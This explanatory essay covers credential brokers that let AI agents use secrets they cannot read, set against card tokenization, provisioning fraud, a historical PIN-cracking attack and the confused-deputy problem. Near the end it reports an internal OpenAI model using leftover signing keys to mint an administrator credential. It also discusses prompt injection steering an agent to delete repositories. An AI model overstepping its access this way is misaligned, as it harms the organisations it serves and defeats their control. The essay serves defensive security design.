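Within three years, mobile payments in shops went from much riskier than other in-person card payments to slightly safer. The OSMP attributes the change to better checks when people add cards to their phones. Banks began to systematically require strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a fingerprint and possession of a registered phone. The introduction of payment tokens and cryptograms can't explain the change, because they were already standard in the major phone wallets in 2022.

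This is before-and-after evidence, and other things also changed. Mobile payments grew from 10% of in-person card payments in 2023 to 19% in 2025, and the newer users may have been less exposed to fraud. In 2024 fraud rose by about €2 million, and the fraud rate fell only because legitimate use grew faster. In 2025 fraud fell by about €2 million while mobile payments grew by 38%. The rate for in-person payments overall stayed flat throughout, so a general improvement in shops does not explain the fall in the mobile rate.

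The Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026) reports €124 of fraud per €100,000 of online card payments in 2025, almost fourteen times the rate for mobile payments in shops. This gap does not measure the value of tokens, because an online thief needs no physical access to a terminal and the two kinds of payment differ in many other ways.

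Payments that a merchant initiates from a stored card, such as subscription renewals, had a still higher fraud rate in 2025, at €222 per €100,000, down from €314 a year earlier. This rate covers both tokenized and non-tokenized cards. The OSMP has been working to restrict remote payments that bypass the usual identity check.

Fraud can also move between channels. Maxime Chipoy, president of the consumer finance site MoneyVox (2023), argued that strong authentication online had worked so well that it pushed fraudsters towards mobile payments, then the "weak link". When mobile enrolment also improved, fraudsters could still deceive customers. According to the Banque de France, fraud that relies on manipulating the customer rose by 34% in 2025 to €516 million. It mainly affected bank transfers, while losses on card payments were stable.

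### A stolen card in the thief's own wallet

In provisioning fraud, a thief obtains a payment token for somebody else's card by entering the stolen card number into a wallet on their own phone. If the bank's identity check is weak, or the thief tricks the cardholder into approving the request, the network issues a genuine token that works only on the thief's phone.

The thief's purchases then pass every later check, because the token is on the right device, the phone has the right key, and each purchase carries a valid cryptogram. Domain restriction guards against someone else stealing the token, so it doesn't stop these purchases.

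The OSMP blamed France's high mobile fraud rate in 2022 mainly on weak enrolment procedures that did not always require strong authentication under the bank's control. Monetico, a payment service that summarised the findings, says most of the mobile fraud came from stolen cards enrolled in wallets. Visa estimated worldwide losses from provisioning fraud at $450 million in 2022. It had an interest in drawing attention to this fraud, because it published the estimate while launching a product that scores each token request from 1 to 99 by its risk of fraud.

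Online shops can create tokens with even less checking. Glenbrook Partners note that a merchant can request a payment token for any card number it receives, without the cardholder having to authenticate. A stolen card number can therefore become a valid token, which is better protected against further theft but is still being used by someone other than the cardholder. Tokens issued after a strong identity check are a small part of the total.

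Fraud can continue after a bank replaces a card, because the network can automatically link existing tokens to the new number so that subscriptions and wallets keep working. Glenbrook Partners warn that this may also update the card in a fraudster's wallet. The bank may therefore need to find and cancel the fraudulent token as well as the old card number.

An identity check at enrolment also happens only once, so a later purchase may need its own. Online merchants can request one through 3-D Secure, which sends details of the purchase to the payer's bank and lets the bank ask the payer for proof of identity. A customer who believes they are talking to their bank may still approve a fraudulent request.

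### More card numbers in fewer places

A vault that holds many card numbers is an attractive target, and the card networks' vaults are very large. Visa reports issuing more than a billion new tokens each quarter, according to Glenbrook Partners. Digital Transactions' *Visa’s Payments Forum Notes a Digital ID Expansion* reports that nearly half of Visa's digital transactions use tokens.

Well-documented thefts from tokenization vaults are hard to find. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how often attackers get in, because companies do not always discover or disclose breaches. Vault breaches would also be rare and cause very large losses, so a few years without a known breach are weak evidence that the risk is low.

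In its guidelines, the PCI Security Standards Council asks merchants to plan for a compromise. If a system that can de-tokenize is suspected of being compromised, the tokenization system should reject its requests. The operator may also need to issue new payment tokens and re-encrypt the card numbers with new keys. The new keys protect the card numbers in the vault, but not copies a thief has already made.

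Card numbers are also less concentrated in the vault than they appear. Some merchants keep card numbers as a fallback, as Glenbrook Partners describe, often because some banks reject tokenized payments more often or do not support network tokens at all. Thieves then have two valuable targets, the vault and the merchant's own store of card numbers.

### The device that gave away PINs

A vault or cryptographic device can also leak a secret while working as designed. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) demonstrated this with the hardware that banks used to check cash-machine PINs.

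A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that keeps cryptographic keys and performs a limited set of commands with them. A bank's programmers could use it to check whether a PIN was correct for an account, but not to retrieve the PIN itself. Since a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, a dishonest programmer would need about 5,000 guesses on average to find one. At some 60 guesses a second, that meant about 24 PINs in a half-hour lunch break.

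Many banks calculated a customer's PIN from the account number. One of the paper's examples goes like this:

1. The module encrypts the account number with a secret key and keeps the first four characters of the result, 3F7C. These are hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F.
2. A cash machine has no letter keys, so a conversion table turns A into 0, B into 1 and so on. The result is 3572.
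3. The module adds an offset, 4344, which allows customers to choose their own PINs. It adds each pair of digits separately and ignores any carry, which gives 7816.

The secret key never left the module, but the caller supplied the conversion table with each request, and many modules accepted any table. Suppose the programmer sends a table that turns 7 into 1 and every other digit into 0, sets the offset to zero, and asks whether the PIN is 0000. The module answers yes if the calculated PIN contains no 7, and no if it contains at least one.

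At most ten such questions reveal which digits are present, and further guesses establish their order. This simple version takes about 24 guesses on average and 46 at worst. Bond and Zieliński then wrote a program that chose each table and guess to make yes and no as close to equally likely as possible. Each answer eliminated roughly half of the remaining PINs, which reduced the average to 15 guesses and the maximum to 24. That average is close to the theoretical limit, because distinguishing 10,000 equally likely PINs takes more than 13 yes-or-no answers on average.

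An attacker could now obtain about 7,000 PINs in the same lunch break. With forged cards and a withdrawal limit of £300 per card, the potential theft rose from £7,200 to £2.1 million, although one person could withdraw only an estimated £30,000 to £50,000 a day.

Bond and Zieliński found that a programmer could attack the module even though it expected each guess in encrypted form. The attacker could intercept the encrypted PIN from a customer's real withdrawal and submit it repeatedly, making small changes to the table and offset. This took an average of 16.5 guesses and did not require a known PIN.

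An alarm that sounded after three failed guesses in a row might not expose the attack, because the programmer could make a couple of guesses just before each of the customer's own withdrawals, which would reset the count. In a laboratory demonstration, the researchers extracted PINs from a real module, the IBM 4758. They concluded from the specification of an older Visa module that the attacks would work there too.

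The obvious fix was to reject unusual tables. If a bank used only the standard table, the module could accept no other. For banks with their own tables, checking that the table still produced the full range of digits would block the attacks that averaged 24 and 15 guesses, but not the version that used a customer's encrypted PIN, because its tables were almost identical to the real one. Bond and Zieliński recommended protecting the table cryptographically, so that the module would accept only authorised versions. They considered it safer still to stop calculating PINs and store random ones, encrypted, in a database.

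## How a credential broker lets an agent use a secret it cannot read

A credential broker is a trusted component that holds credentials outside an agent's reach. The agent chooses the service and writes the request, and the broker adds the credential after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent has no copy to print, store or send to an attacker. Bond and Zieliński's dishonest programmers could likewise use the bank's key but not read it. A broker does not protect the account behind the credential, since the agent can still send any request that the broker will forward.

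### One request through a broker

Suppose a developer wants an agent to read account details from GitHub using OpenAI's sandbox and vault. The developer stores the GitHub credential in the vault as `GITHUB_TOKEN` and lists `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the `GITHUB_TOKEN` environment variable contains a placeholder string instead of the real credential. The placeholder is needed because some programs refuse to start if the variable is empty. Deno's sandboxes also use placeholders, which start with `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_`.

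The broker then has to change a request sent over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. Before a program sends the request, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that it controls its domain name. The program accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority on its trusted list signed it. Encryption and this check normally prevent anyone between the program and the server, including the broker, from reading or altering the request. Whoever builds the sandbox therefore adds another authority to the trusted list inside it, and the broker uses that authority to sign its own certificates.

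The request takes seven steps, which broadly match the account in Docker's *Architecture*:

1. The agent runs a command that asks `api.github.com` for the user's details. The command refers to the variable, so the request contains the placeholder.
2. The sandbox's network routes the request to the broker.
3. The broker presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`. The program in the sandbox accepts it and encrypts the request for the broker, which decrypts it.
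4. The broker checks that the sandbox may connect to this host and that the host may receive this credential.
5. The broker fetches the real credential and puts it where the placeholder was.
6. The broker opens a second encrypted connection, this time to GitHub, and verifies GitHub's certificate before it sends the request.
7. GitHub returns the account details, and the broker passes them back to the sandbox.

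The details then enter the context window like any other output. If the agent prints the variable, it sees the placeholder.

The check in step 4 is difficult because the agent writes the request and can put any host name in it. If the broker read the name from the request but forwarded the request to whatever address the program had tried to reach, an attacker could label their own server `api.github.com` and collect the credential. microsandbox's *Secrets*, the documentation of another sandbox, describes a check against the name the sandbox looked up in DNS (the internet's address directory) and the name used to set up the encrypted connection. Verifying the certificate in step 6 adds protection because the attacker's server has no valid certificate for GitHub's name.

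Anyone who obtains the extra certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the programs in the sandbox. Cloudflare creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key in a process outside the sandbox, according to *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026). One sandbox's stolen key therefore cannot be used against another sandbox.

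A request that bypassed the broker would reach GitHub with the placeholder in it, and GitHub would refuse it, so forcing all traffic through the broker does little to keep the real credential secret. It matters more for controlling what else the agent might send, including other credentials it has come across. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes two routes out of its sandboxes. Both enforce the network rules, but only the proxy that programs must be configured to use attaches credentials.

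### Replacing a placeholder or overwriting a header

Vendors' documentation describes how brokers are supposed to work and shows that they differ in what they require of the agent. It is not evidence of how well they withstand attacks.

OpenAI's brokers look for a placeholder and replace it with the secret. OpenAI's *Shell* describes a version in which the developer's application sends a `domain_secrets` list with each task. Each entry contains a domain, a name such as `API_KEY` and the secret itself. The model and the container receive only the placeholder, `$API_KEY`. A helper process beside the container, called the "auth-translation sidecar", applies the real value to requests for the approved domain. OpenAI states that the raw values do not persist on its API servers, so the application has to keep the secret and send it again with the next task. With the newer vault, OpenAI stores the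 secret and the application refers to the vault by its identifier.

The worked example in *Shell* sends a fake secret to httpbin, a test site that sends back the headers it receives. This is an easy way to confirm that the sidecar works, but a site like that could return a real secret to the agent.

A placeholder resembles a payment token that works at only one merchant. Someone who copies it can't use it without access to the broker, and even with access can use it only for the listed hosts. The placeholder can be easy to guess, because nobody can compute the credential from it. By default, for example, microsandbox uses `$MSB_` followed by the name of the variable.

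The agent must send the placeholder unchanged, which rules out services that require the client to sign each request with its secret and send only the signature. If a program in the sandbox signs a request with the placeholder, the signature is wrong and contains no placeholder to replace. OpenAI advises developers to keep this kind of secret in their own application and let the agent ask the application to perform the operation.

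Docker's usual method, described in its *Credentials*, uses a proxy on the developer's own machine that selects a credential by the request's destination and overwrites the authentication header with it. The proxy uses the Anthropic key for `api.anthropic.com` and the GitHub credential for `api.github.com`. The variable in the sandbox contains the text `proxy-managed` only to satisfy programs that check for a value, and the proxy attaches the credential regardless of what the variable contains.

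As a result, the proxy adds the user's credential to every request that a program in the sandbox sends through it to GitHub, even if the program was not set up to use the credential. Replacing placeholders is slightly more selective, because the request has to contain the right placeholder. In practice the difference is small, since any program the agent runs can usually read the variable that holds the placeholder.

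Overwriting a header fails when a service expects its credential somewhere else, such as in the request body. For these cases, Docker has an experimental feature that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request to the chosen domain. Cloudflare lets developers write the rule as a short program that runs outside the sandbox, where it can add any header and look up a different key for each sandbox. But the developer's code then becomes part of the broker, and a mistake in it could send a credential to the wrong place.

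Brokers also differ in how they handle a changed credential. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, running agents use a new key from their next request. In OpenAI's vault, an existing sandbox keeps the old credential, so the developer has to start a new session to use the new one. OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from the vault doesn't cancel it at the service that issued it.

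### Tool proxies and Git repositories

Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the company's servers, originally had no broker. Code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment variables. Anthropic then moved the credentials out of the sandbox where that code runs, rather than giving Claude credentials with fewer permissions. *Scaling Managed Agents* says that limiting permissions assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited credential, and Anthropic expected that assumption to become less safe as its models improved.

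When Claude calls a tool through MCP, the call now goes to a dedicated proxy with a session identifier. The proxy uses the identifier to find the right credential in a vault, then calls the outside service itself. The agent only asks for a named operation, such as posting a message in Slack, and receives the result. Because it never opens a connection to the service, this setup needs no placeholder or substitute certificate. Neither the model nor the scaffolding around it gets the credential.

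Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* shows how a broker can keep customers' credentials separate. A company that offers a Slack assistant can create a vault for each user. When Alice starts a session, the company's application names her vault, and the proxy uses her access token. Each credential works with one MCP server, whose address nobody can change afterwards. Anthropic can renew expired access tokens, and its interface never returns a stored secret.

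However, anyone with an API key for the company's workspace can start a session that uses any of the workspace's vaults. They could not read Alice's access token, but they could have an agent act in her Slack account. The API key therefore needs about as much protection as the vault.

The agent's side may need its own credential to identify itself to a broker. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source broker from the security company Tuskira. Each request to this broker carries a gateway key and the name of a profile that lists the permitted tools. If the operator has not tied the key to a profile, whoever holds the key can name any profile. A stolen gateway key is still less useful than a stolen GitHub credential, because the key works only at the gateway.

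The secret also has to reach the vault without passing through the agent. Posta, who works on a broker called agentgateway, explains one solution in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*. The first time an agent calls GitHub on a user's behalf, the broker has no credential for that user, so it rejects the call and returns a web address. The user opens the address in their own browser and gives GitHub consent, and GitHub sends an access token to the broker. The broker stores the token under that user and service, and attaches it when the agent retries the call.

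Managed Agents uses a separate method for Git, the program developers use to track and share code. While preparing the sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to download the code and builds the token into the repository's "remote", the saved address for later downloads and uploads. The agent can then run `git push` without handling a credential.

Git often keeps a remote's address in a plain text file inside the repository. If the access token were in that file, the agent would not have to handle it, but any program in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic's post does not specify where the token is stored, but it does state the aim of making credentials unreachable from the sandbox. *Managed Agents*, a republished copy of Anthropic's developer guidance, lists Git operations among the requests to which a proxy attaches credentials outside the sandbox. If the Git method works this way,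 it is also a form of brokering, with the repository's address taking the place of the placeholder.

### Lending signatures instead of a key

SSH is a protocol for logging in to other computers, and many developers also use it to upload code. The user has a public key, which the server stores, and a private key. The user's computer proves that it has the private key by signing data for the connection. A program called an SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, holds the private key and signs on request.

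Docker connects the SSH agent on the developer's machine to the sandbox by default, an arrangement known as agent forwarding. When the AI agent uploads code, Git gets a signature from the SSH agent and uses it to log in. Programs in the sandbox can also get signatures on code changes, but they can't read or copy the private key. Docker's documentation notes that any process in the sandbox can request a signature.

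SSH agent forwarding keeps a private key more secret than a broker can keep an API key. A broker for bearer credentials must send the real secret to the service with every request, so the service and its logs may contain a copy. With forwarding, the SSH server receives only a signature for one connection, much as a shop's terminal receives a one-time cryptogram from a phone. But forwarding works only with services that accept signatures, and most web services that AI agents use expect a bearer credential.

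Each design puts the secret in a different place and so depends on different components:

| Design | What the sandbox has | What has to be trusted with the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder substitution (OpenAI's `domain_secrets`) | A placeholder | The developer's application, OpenAI's sidecar and the approved service |
| Header overwriting (Docker) | The text `proxy-managed` | The proxy and secret store on the developer's machine, and the service |
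| Tool proxy (Anthropic) | Nothing in place of the credential | Anthropic's vault and proxy, and the MCP server that receives the credential |
| Credential built into a Git repository (Anthropic) | A working remote | Anthropic's set-up process and Git proxy, and the site that hosts the code |
| SSH agent forwarding (Docker) | A connection to the SSH agent | The SSH agent and the developer's machine |

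Docker's local sandboxes run the agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel to protect the developer's machine. With OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted services, the credentials are on another company's systems. This protects the developer from the agent, but the developer has to trust that company with credentials for unrelated services.

### A proposed standard that separates decisions from secrets

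In most of these products, the same component decides whether to allow a request and attaches the credential. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes using separate components for these two tasks. Kenneth Hartman, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published the proposal as an Internet-Draft on 29 March 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards.

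The draft has a policy decision point, which approves or refuses requests and has no access to credentials. A separate credential delivery point has access to the vault but may not make policy decisions. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, gives the example of an agent that reads performance figures from Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service:

1. The agent proves its identity with a short-lived certificate, which it gets from a system that checks what program is running and where.
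2. It submits a signed form that names the service, the action, the permissions it wants and how long it needs them.
3. The policy decision point compares the form with its rules and with the agent's usual behaviour. It approves routine requests itself and refers riskier ones to a person.
4. It sends a signed approval to the credential delivery point.
5. The credential delivery point takes the long-lived credential from the vault, uses it to obtain a proxy credential that can only read CloudWatch figures and expires after 60 seconds, and erases its copy of the original.
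6. The agent calls CloudWatch directly with the proxy credential.

The form has a space for the agent's reasons, but the policy decision point must ignore them when it decides, because a compromised agent could write a convincing explanation. The draft allows the text to be used only in later investigations.

The separation limits what an intruder gains by breaking into one part. The policy decision point holds no credentials to copy, but an intruder there could sign approvals that the credential delivery point would honour. If the intruder also controlled an agent, they could obtain proxy credentials for whatever the vault covers. An intruder in the credential delivery point can capture long-lived credentials while that component is using them. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that the recommended design can't eliminate it.

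That design also gives the agent a credential it can read. According to the draft's introduction, the agent "never holds real credentials", but a proxy credential is real enough to work at CloudWatch for 60 seconds. The draft describes three models, and only the first is a credential broker in the sense used here:

| Model | What the agent receives | Hartman's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A: proxy gateway | No credential for the service; the broker attaches it and forwards the request | Use selectively, where a service lacks the features model B needs |
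| B: short-lived credential | A proxy credential with limited permissions, which expires within seconds or minutes | Use by default |
| C: scheduled cancellation | The real long-lived credential, which the broker arranges to cancel afterwards | Avoid, except for old services with no alternative |

Hartman prefers model B mainly for practical reasons. In model A, every request passes through the broker, all work halts if the broker fails, and the broker must support each service's format. In model B, the broker is involved only when it issues a credential. The draft ties each proxy credential to a cryptographic key that the agent creates for it, and the agent must prove with every request that it has the key, so that a stolen copy of the credential is useless.

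Posta argues that most companies should start with model A, because the key makes a stolen credential useless only if the service checks for it. Services don't check for a key when they accept GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys or most access tokens for business software. In those cases the proxy credential is an ordinary bearer credential that expires soon. Posta has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his product implements model A, but his point about services holds for anyone who wants to adopt the draft today. Hartman's own fallback for such services is also model A, with a proxy that checks the key and then attaches the real credential.

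The draft has no official standing. Hartman's IETF page lists it as an individual submission without the backing of a working group, and its only version is 00. It expired on 30 September 2026, apparently without a successor. In July, Sweeney (2026) submitted a separate draft on a related problem, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*.

### Allowlists, redaction and secrets managers

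Brokers often come with other protections, such as a network allowlist, which limits the hosts a sandbox may connect to but doesn't hide or supply credentials. OpenAI's vault has two lists, one for the hosts that the sandbox may reach and one for the hosts that may receive a particular secret. A developer might let an agent download software from several sites but allow only `api.github.com` to receive the GitHub credential.

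The two lists can be independent. By default, Deno lets its sandboxes connect to any host, even when the broker will attach a secret only for one. This protects the secret, but the agent can send anything else it has read to any host. Anthropic lets developers do the reverse and leave a credential unrestricted, and the broker then attaches it for any host that the network rules permit. Only the network allowlist then stops the credential from going to the wrong host, and a broad entry added for downloads also lets the broker send the secret to every host it covers.

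Redaction means searching text for secrets and blanking them out before the model reads it. It can catch a password pasted into a chat or written to a log file, which a broker can't do for secrets it doesn't manage. But redaction can miss passwords because they have no fixed format. It also gives the agent no way to log in, because a blanked-out key doesn't work, and a script in the sandbox may still be able to read the original from disk. Some products combine redaction with brokering. For example, the open-source sandbox devsandbox has a proxy that can attach credentials and redact content, and it must decrypt HTTPS traffic to do either.

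A secrets manager encrypts the secrets it stores and returns a secret to any program with permission to read it. It also records who asked for what and makes credentials easier to replace. But an agent that is allowed to fetch a key can read it. Having another program fetch the key and place it in the sandbox doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a stored secret is still exposed to the agent's code once it is in the environment.

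A credential broker and a secrets manager work well together. Docker's proxy, for example, can fetch a credential from 1Password or Amazon's secrets manager when it needs one, and the sandbox gets only a placeholder.

A product's name does not reliably show which kind of system it is. HEAL Security's *1Password Credential Broker reduces secret sprawl through identity-based credential delivery* describes a product that delivers credentials to "trusted requesters", which sounds closer to a secrets manager with strict identity checks. 1Password defines credential brokering as access without directly possessing long-lived credentials, which still allows handing over short-lived ones. A buyer can tell by asking whether the agent ever receives a string that would work if someone copied it.

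### From Tokenizer to the products of 2026

Brokers for ordinary software came before brokers for agents. In 2023 the hosting company Fly.io wanted to keep secrets out of its main web application, which it considered the part of its system most likely to have a serious flaw. A secrets manager was not enough because most of the secrets were bearer credentials, which the application would have had to read in order to use. An attacker who took over the application could then have read them too.

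*Tokenized Tokens* (2023), by Ben Toews, describes Tokenizer, a small proxy used by Fly.io. When Fly.io receives a new API key, it encrypts the key so that only Tokenizer can decrypt it. The application stores the encrypted key and, to call the outside service, sends Tokenizer the request with that key in a header. Tokenizer then decrypts the key, attaches it to the request and forwards the request to the service.

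Toews compares this to the way payment companies tokenize cards, and named the proxy Tokenizer for that reason. Its encrypted secrets are most like payment tokens made by encrypting the card number, since Tokenizer needs no vault and its private key can decrypt every secret.

An intruder in the application could ask Tokenizer to send a request to the intruder's own server, and Tokenizer would attach the secret. Every later broker faces the same attack. To counter it, Fly.io made it possible to limit each secret to certain hosts. According to the project's description, Tokenizer (2023), the encrypted data also contains instructions for checking who is making the request, so a stolen copy is not enough to use the secret. Tokenizer can also sign requests with a secret, which avoids the problem placeholders have with signatures.

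The same idea reached AI sandboxes within three years. On 3 February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described Deno's placeholders on his blog and noted that the older Tokenizer used the same pattern. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) described the broker in OpenAI's hosted containers on 11 March, and Cloudflare announced its version on 13 April. Anthropic, which already had its tool proxy, added placeholders for command-line programs in a public beta on 9 June, according to VibecodedThis' *Claude Managed Agents Can Now Run on a Schedule* (2026).

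These dates show that several large providers offered brokering by the middle of 2026, but not what share of agents use it. Many developers still have keys in configuration files from before brokering was available. Anthropic names a few customers, including Notion, which uses the placeholders to let agents upload files through its command-line program. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* adds Vercel and LangChain to the list of providers, though Infisical sells security software and benefits if readers think the industry has agreed on the approach.

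Developers who run their own agents have options too. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* documents an open-source broker for the Hermes agent, which otherwise keeps its real API keys inside the sandbox. Tuskira's gateway, which Pogorelec covered on 7 October, is free and runs on the user's own machines. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* that Kong made Token Vault, a product for large companies, generally available in November. An agent logs in to Token Vault with its own identity, and Token Vault supplies the credential for each system the agent is allowed to use.

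## Holding a credential versus being able to use it

Fly.io named its broker Tokenizer after card tokenization, and the comparison suggests a simple argument for brokering:

1. A system that holds only surrogates for secrets is of little value to a thief.
2. A brokered agent holds only surrogates.
3. Therefore, a brokered agent is of little value to a thief.

The payment industry's guidance supports the claim about surrogates. The PCI Security Standards Council's 2011 guidelines state that a payment token needs no protection only if it has "no value to an attacker". Bob Russo, then the Council's general manager, was stricter. iTnews' *PCI Council issues tokenization guidance* quotes him as saying that a payment token must be "unusable if it, or any system it resides on, is compromised" to be out of audit scope. The claim about agents also looks right, since a brokered sandbox contains a string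 such as `$API_KEY` or `proxy-managed` in place of the credential.

The conclusion doesn't follow because Russo's test applies to the system as well as the payment token. Payment tokens stolen from an isolated sales database are worthless because neither the thief nor the database can redeem them. But a brokered agent can redeem its placeholder whenever it sends a request, and it needs that ability to do its work.

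### Testing a sandbox against the card rules

A brokered sandbox easily meets the Council's out-of-scope conditions about recovering the secret. Nobody can compute a GitHub credential from the placeholder `proxy-managed`, and an attacker who takes over the sandbox still can't read the credential, provided the broker works. Whether the sandbox meets the conditions about other channels and leftover copies depends on the developer, who may have moved one key into the broker but left others in files the agent can open.

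To be out of audit scope, a system must meet isolation conditions: it can have no connection to the tokenization system and no credentials that work there. The sandbox fails these conditions because it is connected to the broker by design, and whatever identifies it to the broker, whether a network route or a gateway key, functions as a credential.

A brokered sandbox is still safer than a system that can de-tokenize, because an intruder in that system can keep the card numbers it returns. In payments, the sandbox is more like a shop's server that charges saved cards using high-value tokens. An intruder on that server never sees a card number but can still charge the shop's customers.

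BoxLite, which makes a sandbox with a proxy that attaches credentials, acknowledges that its placeholder is "not an authorization boundary." It explains that code in the sandbox can use the credential's permissions at any allowed host.

Brokering still has a narrower benefit even though it fails the test. A refund server and a vault with a million card numbers are both in audit scope, but the vault is much more valuable to a thief. A copied surrogate is of little value to someone who can't redeem it, and nobody outside the sandbox can redeem a placeholder. A thief therefore gains little by copying what a brokered agent holds, but may gain a great deal by controlling the agent.

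### What brokering removes and what it leaves

A placeholder that turns up a month later in a log, an error message or a vendor's stored transcript is useless to whoever finds it. Leftover debugging statements, the main cause of leaks in Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills, would print only the placeholder. Access also ends with the session, so no one has to remember to cancel the key. GitGuardian retested old keys and found that owners often hadn't cancelled them.

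*Credentials should never reach the model*, a blog post from the AI software vendor DataRobot, makes the usual case for brokers on this basis. With a broker, an attacker who succeeds with prompt injection gets only the ability to make certain requests, and the operator can withdraw that ability. According to DataRobot, brokering turns theft into "at worst, an attempted misuse" that permissions and policy can still catch.

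An agent that uses a brokered credential can still perform every operation the credential permits at the allowed hosts for as long as the session lasts. Misuse fails only if some rule refuses the request. If a GitHub credential allows deletion and the broker forwards every request to `api.github.com`, an instruction to delete a repository succeeds.

The effects of those operations can outlast the session. A deleted repository stays deleted, and anything the agent has read is in its context window, so the agent can send it wherever the network rules permit. If the credential's permissions include creating other credentials, the agent can create one that has never been in the vault, and ending the session won't revoke it. Models can do this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test in which an internal OpenAI model found signing-key material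 left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

Short-lived credentials leave a similar gap. The agent in Hartman's CloudWatch example also queries a database, opens tickets in Jira and notifies a team on Slack. Hartman argues that an attacker who finds only the 60-second CloudWatch credential can't move on to the other services, because the credentials for them "do not exist yet".

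That is true of an attacker who has stolen the one credential and left. An attacker who is steering the agent can have it ask the broker for the next credential, and this agent has legitimate reasons to use all four services. The broker may refuse a request that is unusual for the agent or refer it to a person. The protection then depends on the broker's approval rules, and malicious requests that look like the agent's normal work may still be approved.

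### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on large shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who used the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. Customers couldn't write to SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

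Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system kept the compiler's licence from the customer, just as a broker keeps a key from an agent. The customer couldn't have copied the licence, but Tymshare still lost its billing records because the customer could choose the name of the file the compiler wrote to.

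Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permission to write to the customer's files and Tymshare's permission to write in SYSX. The compiler was supposed to use the customer's permission for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify this to the operating system. Checking the file name wouldn't have helped much, because some people had a legitimate reason to send output to SYSX, and every new sensitive file would have needed another rule. Tymshare added a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications turned out to need more than two.

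Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. Customers had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have passed one to the compiler.

An AI agent with a broker repeats much of this arrangement. The user supplies the authority, through the credential in the vault, but a stranger's web page may supply the name of the repository to delete. The broker plays the operating system's role. When an approved sandbox sends a request to an approved host, the broker attaches the credential, and nothing in the request shows whether the user or the web page prompted it.

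Confused deputies also occur in modern cloud services. Hartman recounts that in February 2024 two security instructors, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, reported one in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which customers give wide access so that it can scan their systems. Under certain conditions, the flaw could expose one customer's security findings to unauthorised third parties. Microsoft rated it critical.

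*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security-tool vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents as well, which would help with part of the problem. Docker's proxy attaches a credential based only on the destination, much as Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's general licence. A broker that required each request to present a reference for one particular repository would prevent an agent from being persuaded to access any other.

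But Hardy's compiler was correct code that had no way to specify which authority it meant to use, whereas prompt injection changes the agent's goal. An agent with capabilities for both the test and production repositories can be tricked into presenting the wrong one. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence things that should be trusted. That standard is hard to meet for an agent that acts on the web pages it reads, wherever its keys are stored.

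### One repository key, held and brokered

The size of the benefit depends on who is misusing the agent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A company has 40 code repositories, and a developer creates a key that can read, change and delete all of them. The key expires after 90 days, and the hosting service accepts up to 5,000 requests an hour from it. In the first case, the developer puts the key in a `.env` file in the agent's sandbox. In the second, a broker attaches the key to the agent's requests during a two-hour session and forwards at most 300 of them. In both cases, something goes wrong at the start of a session on the first day.

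An outsider who copies the held key can use it for 90 × 24 = 2,160 hours. At 5,000 requests an hour, that allows 10.8 million requests. An outsider who compromises the brokered agent has two hours and 300 requests. A misaligned agent that keeps the key to itself has two hours either way, since it acts only while it is running:

| Who misuses the key | Where they can act from | Time available | Most requests |
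|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, key held | Any computer, and so can anyone they pass the key to | 2,160 hours | 10,800,000 |
| Outsider, key brokered | The agent's sandbox only | 2 hours | 300 |
| Misaligned agent, key held | The agent's sandbox | 2 hours | 10,000 |
| Misaligned agent, key brokered | The agent's sandbox | 2 hours | 300 |

The broker takes away more than 99.9% of the outsider's access time and nearly all of its requests. The misaligned agent keeps all of its access time, and its requests fall from 10,000 to 300 only because of the request limit. Without that limit, the broker would not change what the agent could do in the session.

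The figures for the held key are a worst case, because the company might notice the theft and cancel the key. If it did so after ten days, the outsider would have had 240 hours, enough for 1.2 million requests, still far more than the brokered session allows.

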